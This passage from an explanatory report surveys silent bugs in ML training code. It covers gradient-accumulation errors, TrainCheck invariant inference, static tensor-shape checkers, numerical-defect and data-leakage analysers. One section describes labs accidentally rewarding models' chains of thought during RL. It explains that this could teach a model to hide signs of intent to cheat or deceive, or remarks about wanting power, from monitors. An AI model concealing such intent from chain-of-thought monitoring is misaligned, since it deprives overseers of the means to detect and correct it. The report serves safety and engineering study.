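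The same optimiser had another silent error, which its maintainers repaired in 2026. When several GPUs accumulate gradients, each sums the gradients from its own mini-batches, and then the GPUs average their totals. In one configuration, the code took the average before it added the last mini-batch's gradient, so each GPU used only its own gradient for that part. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* compares two runs that used the same data in the same order but split each batch differently. Over ten updates, the average loss was 6.896 in one and 6.999 in the other. The repaired code gave about 6.906 for both, so the first faulty run had a slightly lower loss than a correct one.

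### Chains of thought that reached the grader

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a task before it answers. Developers read it for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. If the reward depends on this text, the model may learn to leave out these signs without changing its behaviour. The reward for a task x and an answer y must therefore be the same for any two chains of thought c and c′, so that R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y).

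Anthropic (2026), in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had broken this rule in about 8% of the model's RL episodes. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether it changed the model's reasoning significantly, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and its performance in mathematics did not suffer, which suggests that the reasoning carried no hidden code there.

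Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more critical. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident, since an earlier error, near the end of training for Opus 4.6, had exposed less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger fault. If 8% of inputs are affected, the chance that 100 independent samples contain at least one affected input is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller fault, the chance is below 1%. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that follows directly from the requirement. The test changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

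In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the mistake too, which it found by building a detector and scanning its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models. Graders with access to the chain of thought scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts.

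OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Graders with and without access to the reasoning gave similar scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

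Redwood mostly agreed, and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is that the comparison could miss small effects. Two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time merely because their prompts differ, which could hide a 1% effect of access. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 in every million attempts overall (Redwood's post mistakenly gives ten times as many). RL runs are now so large that this might be enough to teach the model not to mention such a desire. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such remarks. It also suspects that other influences, such as training on the outputs of earlier models, may matter more than these accidents.

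### Rules inferred from healthy runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, 70 of them from GitHub issues. User code and frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. Like the bug studies described earlier, the collection leaves out errors that nobody managed to diagnose.

They then built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for violations of rules, called invariants, while training is under way. Nobody has to write the rules. TrainCheck infers them from programs that are believed to work, such as official tutorials, in four steps:

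1. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser, together with context such as the iteration and the GPU. For tensors it stores a short fingerprint instead of the values.
2. It generates candidate rules from five templates. One template requires two variables to have equal values, for example, and another requires certain calls to occur in a fixed order.
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those that satisfy a candidate rule and those that do not.
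4. It looks for a precondition that is true of every case in the first group and false of every case in the second. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

For the BLOOM error, the candidate was that two weight tensors hold equal values. This fails for most pairs, with 38 failures for every success, and a method that kept only frequently satisfied rules would have dropped it. In a simplified example, the successful pair has three properties: neither tensor is split, both are on GPUs, and the two belong to different positions in the tensor-parallel group. The failing pairs are on GPUs too, so TrainCheck removes that property. The remaining rule is:

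> Two copies of the same layer's weights must have equal values in the same iteration if both have `tensor_model_parallel = False` and they belong to different tensor-parallel positions.

TrainCheck inferred this from a run on two GPUs. In a reproduction of the bug, clipping first took effect in the second iteration, and TrainCheck reported the violation in the third. Only the LayerNorm weights met the precondition, so the developers knew where to look.

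The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 reproduced errors, six from their study and 14 new ones. It caught 18, all within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two between them, and a shape checker caught one. TrainCheck also helped find the causes of six unresolved user-reported problems, five in DeepSpeed and one in Hugging Face's Accelerate library. In the Accelerate case, a program created its optimiser before a wrapper replaced the model's weights with new ones. The optimiser kept updating the old weights, so the model learned nothing. One of the problems TrainCheck flagged was that the update step changed none of the model's weights.

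That report contained 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant, including warnings that a different kind of model never called ReLU. When TrainCheck learned from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of its rules raised false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs.

One of the two errors TrainCheck missed was a miscalculated number of training steps, which ended training early. It missed this error because it does not track ordinary Python numbers. The other was a function that saved a corrupted copy of the model, which it missed because the fault lay in local variables that it does not record. TrainCheck also interferes with `torch.compile`, and its fingerprints show whether two tensors are equal but not whether their values are reasonable.

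TrainCheck would probably have missed the other three cases above as well. Reversing the sign of a reward leaves the sequence of calls intact, and the weights still change at every update. Example programs from before October 2024 could contain the accumulation error, and it would then have learned the faulty behaviour as normal. Checking whether a reward depends on the chain of thought means comparing two inputs that differ only in that text, and an ordinary training run doesn't supply such pairs.

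A proof that the LayerNorm copies stay equal would cover every model size, number of GPUs and batch of data, and a developer could have it before training starts. TrainCheck observes one run, reports a fault only after it has occurred and relies on rules that may be false outside the examples. It still catches many faults, partly because training repeats the same few steps thousands of times, so a fault in those steps tends to show up almost at once. Programs built on the same libraries also follow many of the same rules. A run-time check also covers the whole system, including parts that a proof about the source code assumes work correctly. For example, one of the 18 errors TrainCheck caught came from a faulty driver that lost data sent between GPUs.

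## Can tensor shape errors be found before a program runs?

Many shape errors can be found before a program runs, because the shape of an operation's result usually depends only on the shapes of its inputs. A checker can therefore follow shapes through the program without calculating any tensor's entries. Most shape errors eventually cause a crash, but it may come hours into a training run. Shapes are harder to check when a size depends on the data, and many checkers accept a program whose shapes all fit but whose result is wrong.

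### Shape rules as equations

Each operation has a condition that its inputs must meet and a formula for the shape of its result. For tensors with two dimensions, the main rules are:

| Operation | Input shapes | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | (i, j) and (k, l) | j = k | (i, l) |
| Reshape to (k, l) | (i, j) | i · j = k · l | (k, l) |
| Concatenation along the second dimension | (i, j) and (k, l) | i = k | (i, j + l) |
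| Addition with broadcasting | (i, j) and (k, l) | i = k or one of them is 1; j = l or one of them is 1 | the larger size in each position |

In broadcasting, an array library stretches a dimension of size 1 to match the other tensor. If one tensor has fewer dimensions, the library lines up the two shapes from the right and adds dimensions of size 1 on the left. This is how the clothing classifier adds one row of 512 numbers to all 64 rows of a batch. In a reshape, the programmer may write −1 for one size, and the framework works it out from the others.

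A shape condition can depend on the sizes of several tensors. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) gives the example of a function that stacks the matrices B, C and B vertically and multiplies A by the result. B and C must have the same number of columns, and if B has b rows and C has c rows, A must have 2b + c columns.

To see how a checker finds a mismatch, suppose a programmer changes the classifier so that its second layer receives the original picture as well as the first layer's output. They join the two tensors but forget to enlarge the second layer's table, which still has 512 rows and 10 columns. Let n be the number of pictures in a batch.

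1. Flattening reshapes (n, 1, 28, 28) to (n, a). The condition is 784n = a · n, so a = 784.
2. The first layer multiplies by a table of shape (784, 512). The condition a = 784 holds, and the result has shape (n, 512).
3. Adding 512 numbers to each row and applying ReLU leave the shape unchanged.
4. Concatenation with the flattened picture requires n = n and gives (n, 512 + 784), or (n, 1296).
5. The second layer multiplies by a table of shape (512, 10). The condition is 1296 = 512, which is false.

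No value of n can repair the last equation, so the program fails on every batch. The second table needs 1,296 rows.

Other errors occur only for some values of n. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network* (Jhoo, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that reshapes every batch to (64, −1). This works for a full batch of 64 pictures. The classifier's last batch has only 32 pictures, or 25,088 numbers, which the framework would arrange in 64 rows of 392. Each row would hold half a picture, but the next layer expects 784 numbers per row, so the program would stop with an error after 937 successful updates. A test on the first few batches would not find this error.

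### Why the equations are hard to obtain

When a checker knows every size, it only has to do arithmetic. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the sizes.

Some tensor sizes are known only at run time. A program may read an image from a file, and that image may have one colour channel or three. If an operation selects the positive entries of a tensor, the length of the result depends on the tensor's values.

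Other sizes depend on ordinary Python values. The output of a reshape has one dimension for each entry in its shape argument, so the checker must determine what that argument contains, even if another function built it. Python makes this harder because a program can select functions and attributes at run time, for example by looking them up by a name stored in a string.

Even in theory, no checker can decide for every program with unknown sizes whether the program can run on some input without a shape error. Concatenation adds sizes and reshape multiplies them, so shape conditions can express any polynomial equation in whole numbers. A theorem from 1970 establishes that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

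### Following shapes through the whole program

*Static Analysis of Shape in TensorFlow Programs* (Lagouvardos, Dolby and colleagues, 2020) presents Pythia, an analysis tool that needs no annotations. Pythia translates the Python program into simpler statements and applies several hundred logical rules until they yield no new facts. Some rules track which values can reach which variables, and others calculate shapes. If a variable can hold tensors of three different shapes, Pythia keeps all three instead of merging them into one vague description.

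Pythia also analyses a function separately for each place that calls it. One of its test programs calls a convolution helper function twice. Convolution slides a small window over a picture. The window here is 5 pixels wide and stays inside the picture, so the first call shrinks a picture from 28 pixels across to 24. Another helper, which also runs twice, halves that to 12. The second convolution gives 8, and halving gives 4. The programmer had reshaped the result as if it were 7 pixels across, which would have been right if the convolutions had padded the edges. An analyser that did not keep the two convolution calls separate could not have derived the correct width of 4.

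Pythia reports an error when an operation must fail and a warning when it would run but probably does something unintended. For example, suppose a program declares that its input has shape (unknown, 784), supplies 36 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels and reshapes them to (−1, 24, 24, 1). The reshape succeeds because 36 × 784 = 49 × 576, but it produces 49 meaningless pictures of 24 by 24 pixels. Pythia ignores the unknown batch size, compares 784 with 576 and issues a warning.

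Lagouvardos and colleagues tested Pythia on 14 shape bugs that Zhang and colleagues had collected from Stack Overflow, and on the repaired programs. It found 11 of the bugs and took 0.26 seconds per program on average. Its only false alarm was a warning that appeared in both the buggy and repaired versions of one program. Two of the three programs whose bugs it missed read their data from a file, and nothing in the code indicated the data's shape. The test was small, and it favoured Pythia because it left out the bugs from GitHub, where programs use many libraries that Pythia does not model. Pythia works only with the first version of TensorFlow.

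PyTea, the tool that Jhoo and colleagues built for PyTorch, uses an SMT solver:

1. It translates the program into a small language in which tensor operations only transform shapes.
2. It follows every path through the program's branches, given the exact command-line settings. It writes out loops with a fixed number of rounds in full. For the loop over the data, it examines one full batch and one incomplete batch.
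3. On each path it collects facts, such as "a picture has between one and four channels", and requirements, such as j = k for a matrix multiplication.
4. It asks the solver for sizes that satisfy all the facts but violate a requirement. If such sizes exist, they are a counterexample. If none exist, the path has no shape error. If the solver takes too long, PyTea reports that it does not know.

The number of paths can double with each branch, so a network of 24 blocks that each randomly run or skip a layer has 2²⁴ paths, or almost 17 million. PyTea follows only one side of a branch if both sides produce the same shape, neither has side effects, and the requirements don't depend on the branch condition. Most branches inside networks qualify, because the next layer expects the same shape either way.

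Jhoo and colleagues ran PyTea on 11 official PyTorch example projects. It handled six without changes and three after changes to the code, and it failed on two. Each successful analysis took at most 2.4 seconds. PyTea also found the artificial error that the researchers inserted just before the loss calculation. This shows that PyTea can follow shapes to the end of a network, but because they inserted the same kind of error every time, it doesn't show what share of real errors PyTea would catch. PyTea found all six PyTorch shape errors that they collected from Stack Overflow, as well as a real fault in one of the official examples, which crashed on black-and-white pictures.

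PyTea does not track the values inside tensors. For example, one program selects entries with a mask that always contains 4b² − 4b true values, where b is the batch size, and reshapes them into 2b rows. The result always has 2b − 2 columns, but PyTea cannot determine this because it doesn't count the true values. Because of limits like this, Jhoo and colleagues call PyTea a bug-finder rather than a verifier, although they saw no false alarms or missed errors in their experiments.

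### Checking shapes during a run

A checker can avoid many of these problems by running the program. ShapeFlow (Verma and Su, 2020) replaces TensorFlow's functions with same-named versions that calculate only shapes. Python itself then resolves the branches, loops and function calls. On 52 programs from earlier bug studies, ShapeFlow raised no false alarms and missed one error. On average, it reached errors 499 times as fast as TensorFlow when the program used its full training set, and 24 times as fast with a smaller sample of the data. Extreme cases, including one that was more than 23,000 times as fast, raise the first average considerably. A ShapeFlow run covers only the input shapes that occur in it, so it will miss the crash on black-and-white pictures if all the sample pictures are in colour.

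Programmers can also state the shapes they expect. The library jaxtyping lets them annotate a function's input as `Float[Tensor, "batch 784"]`, and a second package, such as typeguard or beartype, checks the actual tensor whenever the program calls the function. If "batch" appears in the annotations of two inputs, those dimensions must have the same size. jaxtyping works with PyTorch, NumPy and TensorFlow as well as JAX. The check can handle sizes that depend on data, because they are known by the time of the call. But it can't find an error before the call, so an error in the classifier's 938th batch would still surface only at the 938th update. Its main advantage over an ordinary crash is that it identifies the function and dimension at fault. It can also reject shapes that would not have caused a crash.

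*Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (2021) combines static and run-time checks for Swift programs. A static analyser collects programmers' assertions about tensor shapes and reports an error only if it can prove that the assertions contradict each other. A program that passes may still contain a shape error, which the same assertions can catch at run time.

### Putting sizes into types

A type checker can establish that a function is correct for all sizes without seeing the code that calls it. For this, its types must contain sizes. The type of matrix multiplication then becomes:

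for all m, n and d: Tensor(m, n) → Tensor(n, d) → Tensor(m, d)

The two occurrences of n express the condition j = k from the table. Types that depend on values in this way are called dependent types. The general-purpose language Idris has them, as do proof assistants such as Lean. Dex and Futhark are research languages designed for array programs. A Futhark function can declare size parameters like m, n and d, while a Dex type records the set of indices for each dimension.

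Programmers have to leave Python to use these languages, which can be demanding. For example, a checker may have to recognise that a tensor of length m + n is acceptable where a function expects n + m. *Tensors Fitting Perfectly* points out that type checking is undecidable in the most expressive systems, and that programmers may have to guide the checker even when their code is correct.

Gradual typing makes shape checking easier to adopt by letting programmers leave out any size. In *Generalizing Shape Analysis with Gradual Types*, Migeed, Reed and colleagues (2024) write Dyn for an unknown size. The checker replaces equality with a weaker relation called consistency, and Dyn is consistent with every number. This relation is not transitive, since 2 and 4 are each consistent with Dyn but not with each other. The checker can therefore miss a mismatch between two sizes if it compares each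 of them only with Dyn.

Suppose a program passes the same batch of images to two convolutions, one expecting two channels and the other four. The program must crash on any input. But if the programmer has annotated the batch as (Dyn, Dyn, Dyn, Dyn), which leaves all four dimensions unspecified, each convolution passes the check separately. Migeed and colleagues find the error by translating the program into constraints for an SMT solver and requiring the number of channels to be an actual number. That number would have to equal both 2 and 4, so the solver finds no solution, which shows the programmer that no input can work.

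Migeed and colleagues' tool supports 50 PyTorch operations and tensors with up to four dimensions. For ResNet50, an image classifier, it found a complete set of sizes in five seconds. When the researchers also restricted the range of some sizes, it took almost six minutes. Without reshaping, the constraints belong to a class that a solver can always decide, though possibly slowly. Reshape and two related operations add conditions on products of sizes, and the researchers did not know whether the problem remains decidable with them. The solver usually solved these constraints anyway, but some of the larger tests reached a five-minute time limit.

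Shape information is also useful to compilers. Many programs contain branches such as "if the tensor has four dimensions", which network compilers handle badly. If the constraints show that only one outcome is possible, the compiler can delete the branch. In five language models, Migeed and colleagues removed between 40% and 100% of the branches that had prevented PyTorch from capturing the program as a single graph. Each deletion is valid for a range of input shapes, whereas an existing tool that also removed branches had tested only one input.

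### Pyrefly in late 2026

Pyrefly, a Python type checker from Meta, brings sizes in types to ordinary Python code. Its shape checking is still experimental. At a conference in 2026 its developers presented a version for PyTorch only, and according to Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* it now covers NumPy and JAX as well. A shortened classifier, without the added numbers and the ReLU, could look like this:

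```python
def scores[N: IntVar](
    pictures: Tensor[[N, 784]],
    w1: Tensor[[784, 512]],
    w2: Tensor[[512, 10]],
) -> Tensor[[N, 10]]:
    hidden = pictures @ w1     # inferred: Tensor[[N, 512]]
    return hidden @ w2
```

Here `@` is matrix multiplication and `N` is a symbolic integer that stands for any batch size. The programmer annotates the function's inputs and output. Pyrefly works out the shape of `hidden` and displays it in the editor. If `w2` had 500 rows, Pyrefly would report an error that applies to every `N`.

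Sizes can also be expressions. For example, concatenating a tensor that has C1 channels with one that has C2 gives a tensor with C1 + C2 channels. Another type, `Int[N]`, connects these symbols to ordinary Python numbers, so a program can read a size from one tensor and use it to create another.

A fixed signature can describe matrix multiplication, but not an operation whose output shape depends on an argument's value. Pyrefly describes those operations with short functions, written in a small subset of Python, that take a shape and return a shape. For example, the function for NumPy's `expand_dims`, which inserts a dimension of size 1, turns (3, 4) into (3, 1, 4) for position 1 and into (3, 4, 1) for position −1. It reports an error if the position is out of range. According to Pyrefly's *Contributing to Tensor Shape Support*, a few constructs need special logic inside the checker, including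 `nn.Sequential`, which chains the layers in the classifier's script.

Pyrefly compares two sizes without a solver, by simplifying both and checking whether the resulting expressions are identical, according to *Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026). It can reduce 2 · C // 2 to C, where // means division rounded down. But it can't reduce N · (D // N) to D, because the two differ when N does not divide D. For example, if D = 10 and N = 4, then N · (D // N) is 8. Language models often split D numbers into N equal groups and later rejoin them. The programmer knows that N divides D but can't declare this in Pyrefly, so Pyrefly's *Shape Types* recommends suppressing the error on that line, which also hides any real mistake of the same kind there.

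Programmers still have to write annotations in several places besides function and class boundaries. An operation without a shape rule returns a tensor of unknown shape, and the programmer can state the correct one. Pyrefly does not track the result of multiplying a symbolic size by a plain Python integer variable. Putting layers of different sizes in a list also loses information, which the programmer can restore afterwards. If a size depends on the data, as when a program selects the positive entries of a tensor, the documentation recommends writing just `Tensor`, which turns off shape checking for that value. Users also need to install shape descriptions for their library. Pyrefly does not show shape errors in its basic mode, which is the default for a project without type-checker settings.

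### Typing problem or whole-program analysis?

Lagouvardos and colleagues argued that type systems are poorly suited to checking tensor shapes. Their main example is the helper function for convolution. For a picture i pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and a step of s pixels, the output width is i/s rounded up if the function pads the edges, and (i − k + 1)/s rounded up if it does not. A type for this function would have to include this arithmetic and select the right formula based on a string, the name of the padding method. They concluded that a typed version of TensorFlow would either need a lot of help from programmers or lose some flexibility. A whole-program analysis avoids the problem because it can use the actual arguments at each call.

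In *CheckedShapes*, Pock, Taruno and Xu translated PyTorch programs into Lean to challenge this view, but ended up agreeing with it. PyTorch's matrix multiplication also accepts tensors with extra leading dimensions, as long as these match. In Lean, its type requires that, for some list v, the first tensor has shape v followed by (m, n) and the second has shape v followed by (n, d). For shapes (3, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 5), a person can easily see that v is (3), but Lean has to find v by itself, and Pock and colleagues found its automation poorly suited to this.

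Pyrefly's developers agree that it is impractical to describe thousands of irregular operators with ever more expressive types, so they write the rules as small programs. Pyrefly also avoids much of the difficulty that Pock and colleagues met, because it simplifies expressions instead of searching for unknowns. Their approach weakens the case against typing, since a type system can handle irregular operators without expressing each one as a type.

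The remaining disagreement is about where the information at function boundaries should come from. A whole-program analysis takes it from the callers, so programmers write nothing extra, but the tool must analyse all the code between the source of the data and the function. It also has little information when it analyses a library function without its callers. A type checker takes the information from annotations and can check each function separately. Many programmers already write shapes in comments, so adding annotations may take little extra work. Pyrefly's developers converted one small language model by hand and then had an AI agent convert others, which usually took no more than two attempts.

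The evidence does not show which approach finds more errors. Pythia and PyTea were tested on known bugs. Pyrefly's developers report that a range of working models pass with few suppressed errors. This result shows that the annotations are practical, but it does not measure how many bugs the checker would catch. Neither approach can determine a size that depends on the data, so programs will still need some run-time checks.

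### When the shapes fit but the result is wrong

One bug Pythia found was a misuse of broadcasting. Suppose a network makes one prediction for each of three examples. Its last matrix multiplication gives predictions of shape (3, 1), while the targets have shape (3). The program subtracts the targets from the predictions, squares the differences and takes the average.

Lined up from the right, the shapes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so broadcasting stretches both to (3, 3). The program subtracts every target from every prediction. With targets 0, 3 and 6 and perfect predictions, the differences are:

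| | Target 0 | Target 3 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction 0** | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| **Prediction 3** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Prediction 6** | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Only the diagonal entries should count, and they are all zero, but the program averages the squares of all nine entries and gets 108/9 = 12. If the network always predicts 3, every row is 3, 0, −3, and the loss is 54/9 = 6. The faulty loss is therefore lower for a network that ignores its input than for a perfect one.

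The gradient shows what training will do. The derivative of the faulty loss with respect to prediction p_i is

(2/9) · [(p_i − 0) + (p_i − 3) + (p_i − 6)] = (2/3) · (p_i − 3).

The correct derivative is (2/3) · (p_i − t_i), where t_i is the example's own target. The fault replaces each target with the average target, so every prediction moves towards 3. If a network starts by predicting 0 everywhere, its loss falls from 15 to 6 during training, which a developer could easily mistake for slow progress. A test with a single example would not reveal the fault, because subtracting an array of shape (1) from one of shape (1, 1) gives the correct shape and the correct loss.

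No operation in this program violates its condition, so a checker that looks only for operations that must fail will accept it. Pythia issues a warning because broadcasting has stretched a dimension of size 1. It does not warn when the classifier adds 512 numbers to every row, because there the second tensor lacks a dimension instead of having one of size 1. But the rule would also flag legitimate code, such as subtracting a tensor of row means, of shape (64, 1), from a batch of shape (64, 512). An annotation is more precise. If the loss function is annotated to take predictions and targets that both have shape (n), jaxtyping or Pyrefly can reject predictions of shape (3, 1).

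Annotations that give only sizes are less help with the transposed 28-by-28 pictures mentioned earlier, because transposing a square picture does not change its shape. If a program transposes the average training picture by mistake before subtracting it from each picture, it subtracts the average for row 5, column 2 from the pixel in row 2, column 5. PyTea's rule for transposing, for example, calculates the new shape but does not record where the values went.

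Symbolic sizes catch some of these errors. If a function accepts pictures of shape (H, W), a type checker can't assume that H equals W, so it rejects a subtraction of (W, H) from (H, W) inside the function. But if the caller passes a 28-by-28 picture that is already transposed, H and W both equal 28 and the check succeeds.

Named dimensions would catch this case too, because the names move with the axes when the program transposes a tensor. The subtraction could then report an error or match the axes by name. Names would also prevent the broadcasting error. If the predictions have dimensions "example" and "output" and the targets have only "example", a library that matches dimensions by name will pair each prediction with its own target, so the result has shape (3, 1) and the loss for perfect predictions is zero.

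Dimension names have to be assigned correctly, so they would not help if the code that loads the images swaps height and width. They also would not reveal entries in the wrong order within a dimension, such as swapped red and blue channels or labels shifted by one image.

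## What else can static analysis find in training code?

Some static analyses track the values inside a tensor or the data those values came from, which a shape checker does not. They can therefore catch some errors that leave every shape correct, such as taking the logarithm of zero or letting test data influence training. In principle, they could also check whether a reward depends on text it should ignore.

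### Logarithms of zero and other numerical defects

The TensorFlow tutorial program that crashed after 8,000 steps took the logarithm of a probability that had reached zero. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes DEBAR, a tool that looks for such defects before training. DEBAR starts with an interval for every input and weight, applies interval analysis to the network's operations, and compares the results with a list of unsafe values. For example, eˣ overflows in 32-bit arithmetic if x exceeds about 88.7, and a logarithm is unsafe if its input can fall below the smallest positive number the format can hold.

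Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a similar tool, RANUM, in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*. They work through a small classifier with two inputs and two classes. Like the clothing classifier, it uses softmax to turn its scores z into probabilities p, then takes their logarithms. Suppose the inputs, weights and biases (the added numbers) all lie in [−10, 10].

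1. Each score starts as the sum of two products, so it lies in [−200, 200].
2. Adding a bias widens this to [−210, 210].
3. A probability is smallest when its own score is −210 and the other is 210. It is then 1/(1 + e⁴²⁰), or about 10⁻¹⁸², which a 32-bit number rounds to 0.
4. The input of the logarithm therefore lies in [0, 1]. This includes zero, so the tool issues a warning.

Now suppose that the weights and biases lie in [−1, 1] instead. The scores lie in [−21, 21], and the smallest probability is 1/(1 + e⁴²), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A 32-bit number can represent this, so an analyser with a precise rule for softmax can approve ln p. The code is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about the weights has changed. (The program also calculates ln(1 − p), which remains unsafe because the largest p rounds to 1.)

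Before training, nobody knows what the weights will be, so DEBAR takes their ranges from the code that initialises them and uses [−1, 1] for weights that start at zero. Training can move weights outside these ranges, so if DEBAR gives no warning, the code is guaranteed to be safe only while the weights stay inside them.

Interval bounds also grow quickly with the size of the network. In the clothing classifier, weights and biases in [−1, 1] allow middle values of up to 785 and scores of up to 512 × 785 + 1 = 401,921. An analyser would warn about almost any separate softmax and logarithm there. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss avoids the problem by combining the two operations. If m is the largest score, it calculates

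ln p_y = (z_y − m) − ln Σ_k exp(z_k − m).

One term of the sum is e⁰ = 1 and the other nine lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithm's input lies between 1 and 10 whatever the weights are. To establish this, an analyser must use the fact that m is the largest of the scores. If it treats m as an independent number, it will raise a false alarm.

DEBAR tracks some relations between values, but only linear ones. One program calculates the width of a rectangle as (c + o) − (c − o), where the centre c lies in [−1, 1] and the offset o in [1, 2]. Plain intervals give [0, 3] − [−3, 0] = [0, 6], which includes 0, so a later division by the area looks unsafe. DEBAR simplifies the width to 2o, which lies in [2, 4]. In experiments, tracking such relations removed 411 of 641 false alarms. To save time, DEBAR also uses one interval for a whole block of a tensor. When it kept a separate interval for every entry,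 the analysis exceeded a 30-minute limit on 33 of 57 networks.

DEBAR found all the known defects in nine faulty networks. It issued 529 warnings on 48 networks from TensorFlow's research collection, and 299 of them were correct. However, 202 of those came from a single network, and one mistake can cause several warnings. Zhang, Ren and colleagues emphasise an accuracy of 93% over all the operations checked, but most of those operations were safe, so a tool that never issued a warning would have scored 90.5%.

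RANUM found all 79 known defects in a collection of 63 programs, while DEBAR found 48. DEBAR missed the others because it cannot analyse PyTorch programs that build their graph of operations as they run. To try to show that a failure can happen, RANUM also searches for weights and an input that trigger it, and then for a training example that produces such weights in one update. This succeeded in 93% of runs. Such an example proves that the failure is possible, but not that training on real data would lead to it. Li and colleagues looked up the original projects for 53 of the defects and judged that 13 needed no repair. Some of these would cause a failure only if a randomly initialised divisor were extremely close to zero.

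RANUM also suggests repairs, usually by clipping a value to a safe range. Clipping p at 10⁻⁶ prevents ln 0 but makes the derivative zero whenever p is below 10⁻⁶, so training can no longer raise p. In two cases, the developers had instead added 10⁻⁶ to p, which keeps the derivative positive.

### Test data that influence training

Developers estimate how well a model will work by testing it on data not used to train it. If the test data influence training, which is called data leakage, the reported accuracy is usually too high. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with 200 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, 0 or 1. The paper's program first selects the 25 columns that best match the labels, then splits the examples into training and test sets, and finally trains a classifier. No model can do better than chance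 on such data, yet the program reports an accuracy of 0.76.

The error is that the program selected columns before splitting the data. Some of the 10,000 random columns match the labels by chance, and the program chose columns that match in the test examples too. If it had split the data first and selected columns using only the training set, the expected accuracy would have been about 0.5.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues built a static analyser for Python notebooks, which are documents made up of short pieces of code called cells. It traces each data set from its source to functions such as `fit`, which trains a model, and `predict`, which applies it. Along the way, it distinguishes operations that treat each row separately, such as replacing missing values with zero, from those that combine rows, such as calculating an average. If a row-combining operation carries information from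 the test data into the training data, the analyser reports leakage. It also looks for two other kinds:

| Kind of leakage | Typical cause | Share of notebooks with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Scaling or selecting columns before the split | 12.3% |
| Overlap | Training on some of the test rows, or on copies of them | 6.5% |
| Repeated testing | Comparing several models on the same test data, with no fresh data for a final test | 18.5% |

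Repeated testing inflates the score because developers tend to keep the model that happened to do best. If 20 models guess independently on 100 examples with two classes, the best will get about 59% right on average.

The percentages come from 107,603 notebooks on GitHub, of which 29.6% had at least one warning. Warnings were less common in tutorials (16.2%) than in homework assignments (33.0%). The researchers checked a sample of 100 notebooks by hand and found that 40 of the analyser's 41 reports were correct but that it had missed 19 other cases, so the true share of notebooks with leakage may be higher. But the analyser cannot detect whether a developer has kept a fresh test set outside the notebook. The study also did not measure how much each leak changed the reported accuracy, and the researchers note that preprocessing leakage often has little effect when training and test data are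 similar.

Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban developed an analysis meant to prove the absence of data leakage. *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, the full version of their work, defines this absence to mean that changing one row of the input may change the training data or the test data, but never both.

Suppose a file contains the values 3, 9, 9 and 9. A program rescales them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then trains on the first two and tests on the last two. The training data are (0, 1) and the test data are (1, 1). If the first value changes to 9, all four values are equal and the program rescales them to 0. Both sets have changed, so there is leakage. If the program splits the values first and rescales each half separately, the same change turns the training data from (0, 1) into (0, 0) and leaves the test data at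 (0, 0).

To check this without running the program, the analyser records for each variable the source file, the columns, a range of rows, and whether the program has combined rows. At the end, the training and test data must come from separate rows. If they come from the same file, the program must not have combined any rows beforehand. In one case, a programmer used all rows up to and including row `split` for training and all rows from `split` onwards for testing, so one row was in both sets. The analyser can detect this overlap from the row ranges, but the one by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues would miss it because it assumes that such splits are correct. With a large data set, a single shared row would hardly affect the accuracy, but the same mistake could involve many rows.

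Urban and colleagues tested their analyser on 2,111 notebooks from competitions on the website Kaggle. Users can run a notebook's cells in any order, so the analyser examined many possible sequences of up to five cells. It raised 27 alarms, and data scientists at Microsoft confirmed 25 of them, in at most 16 notebooks. The tool built by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues gave warnings about preprocessing leakage in more than half of their 670 Kaggle notebooks. The two samples came from different competitions and the tools recognise different functions, so the figures do not show how common leakage is on Kaggle. Urban and colleagues did not count the leaks that their tool missed. They proved the analysis sound for a small model language, but the tool handles only part of Python and can miss leaks when two names refer to the same table.

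### Rewards that must ignore the chain of thought

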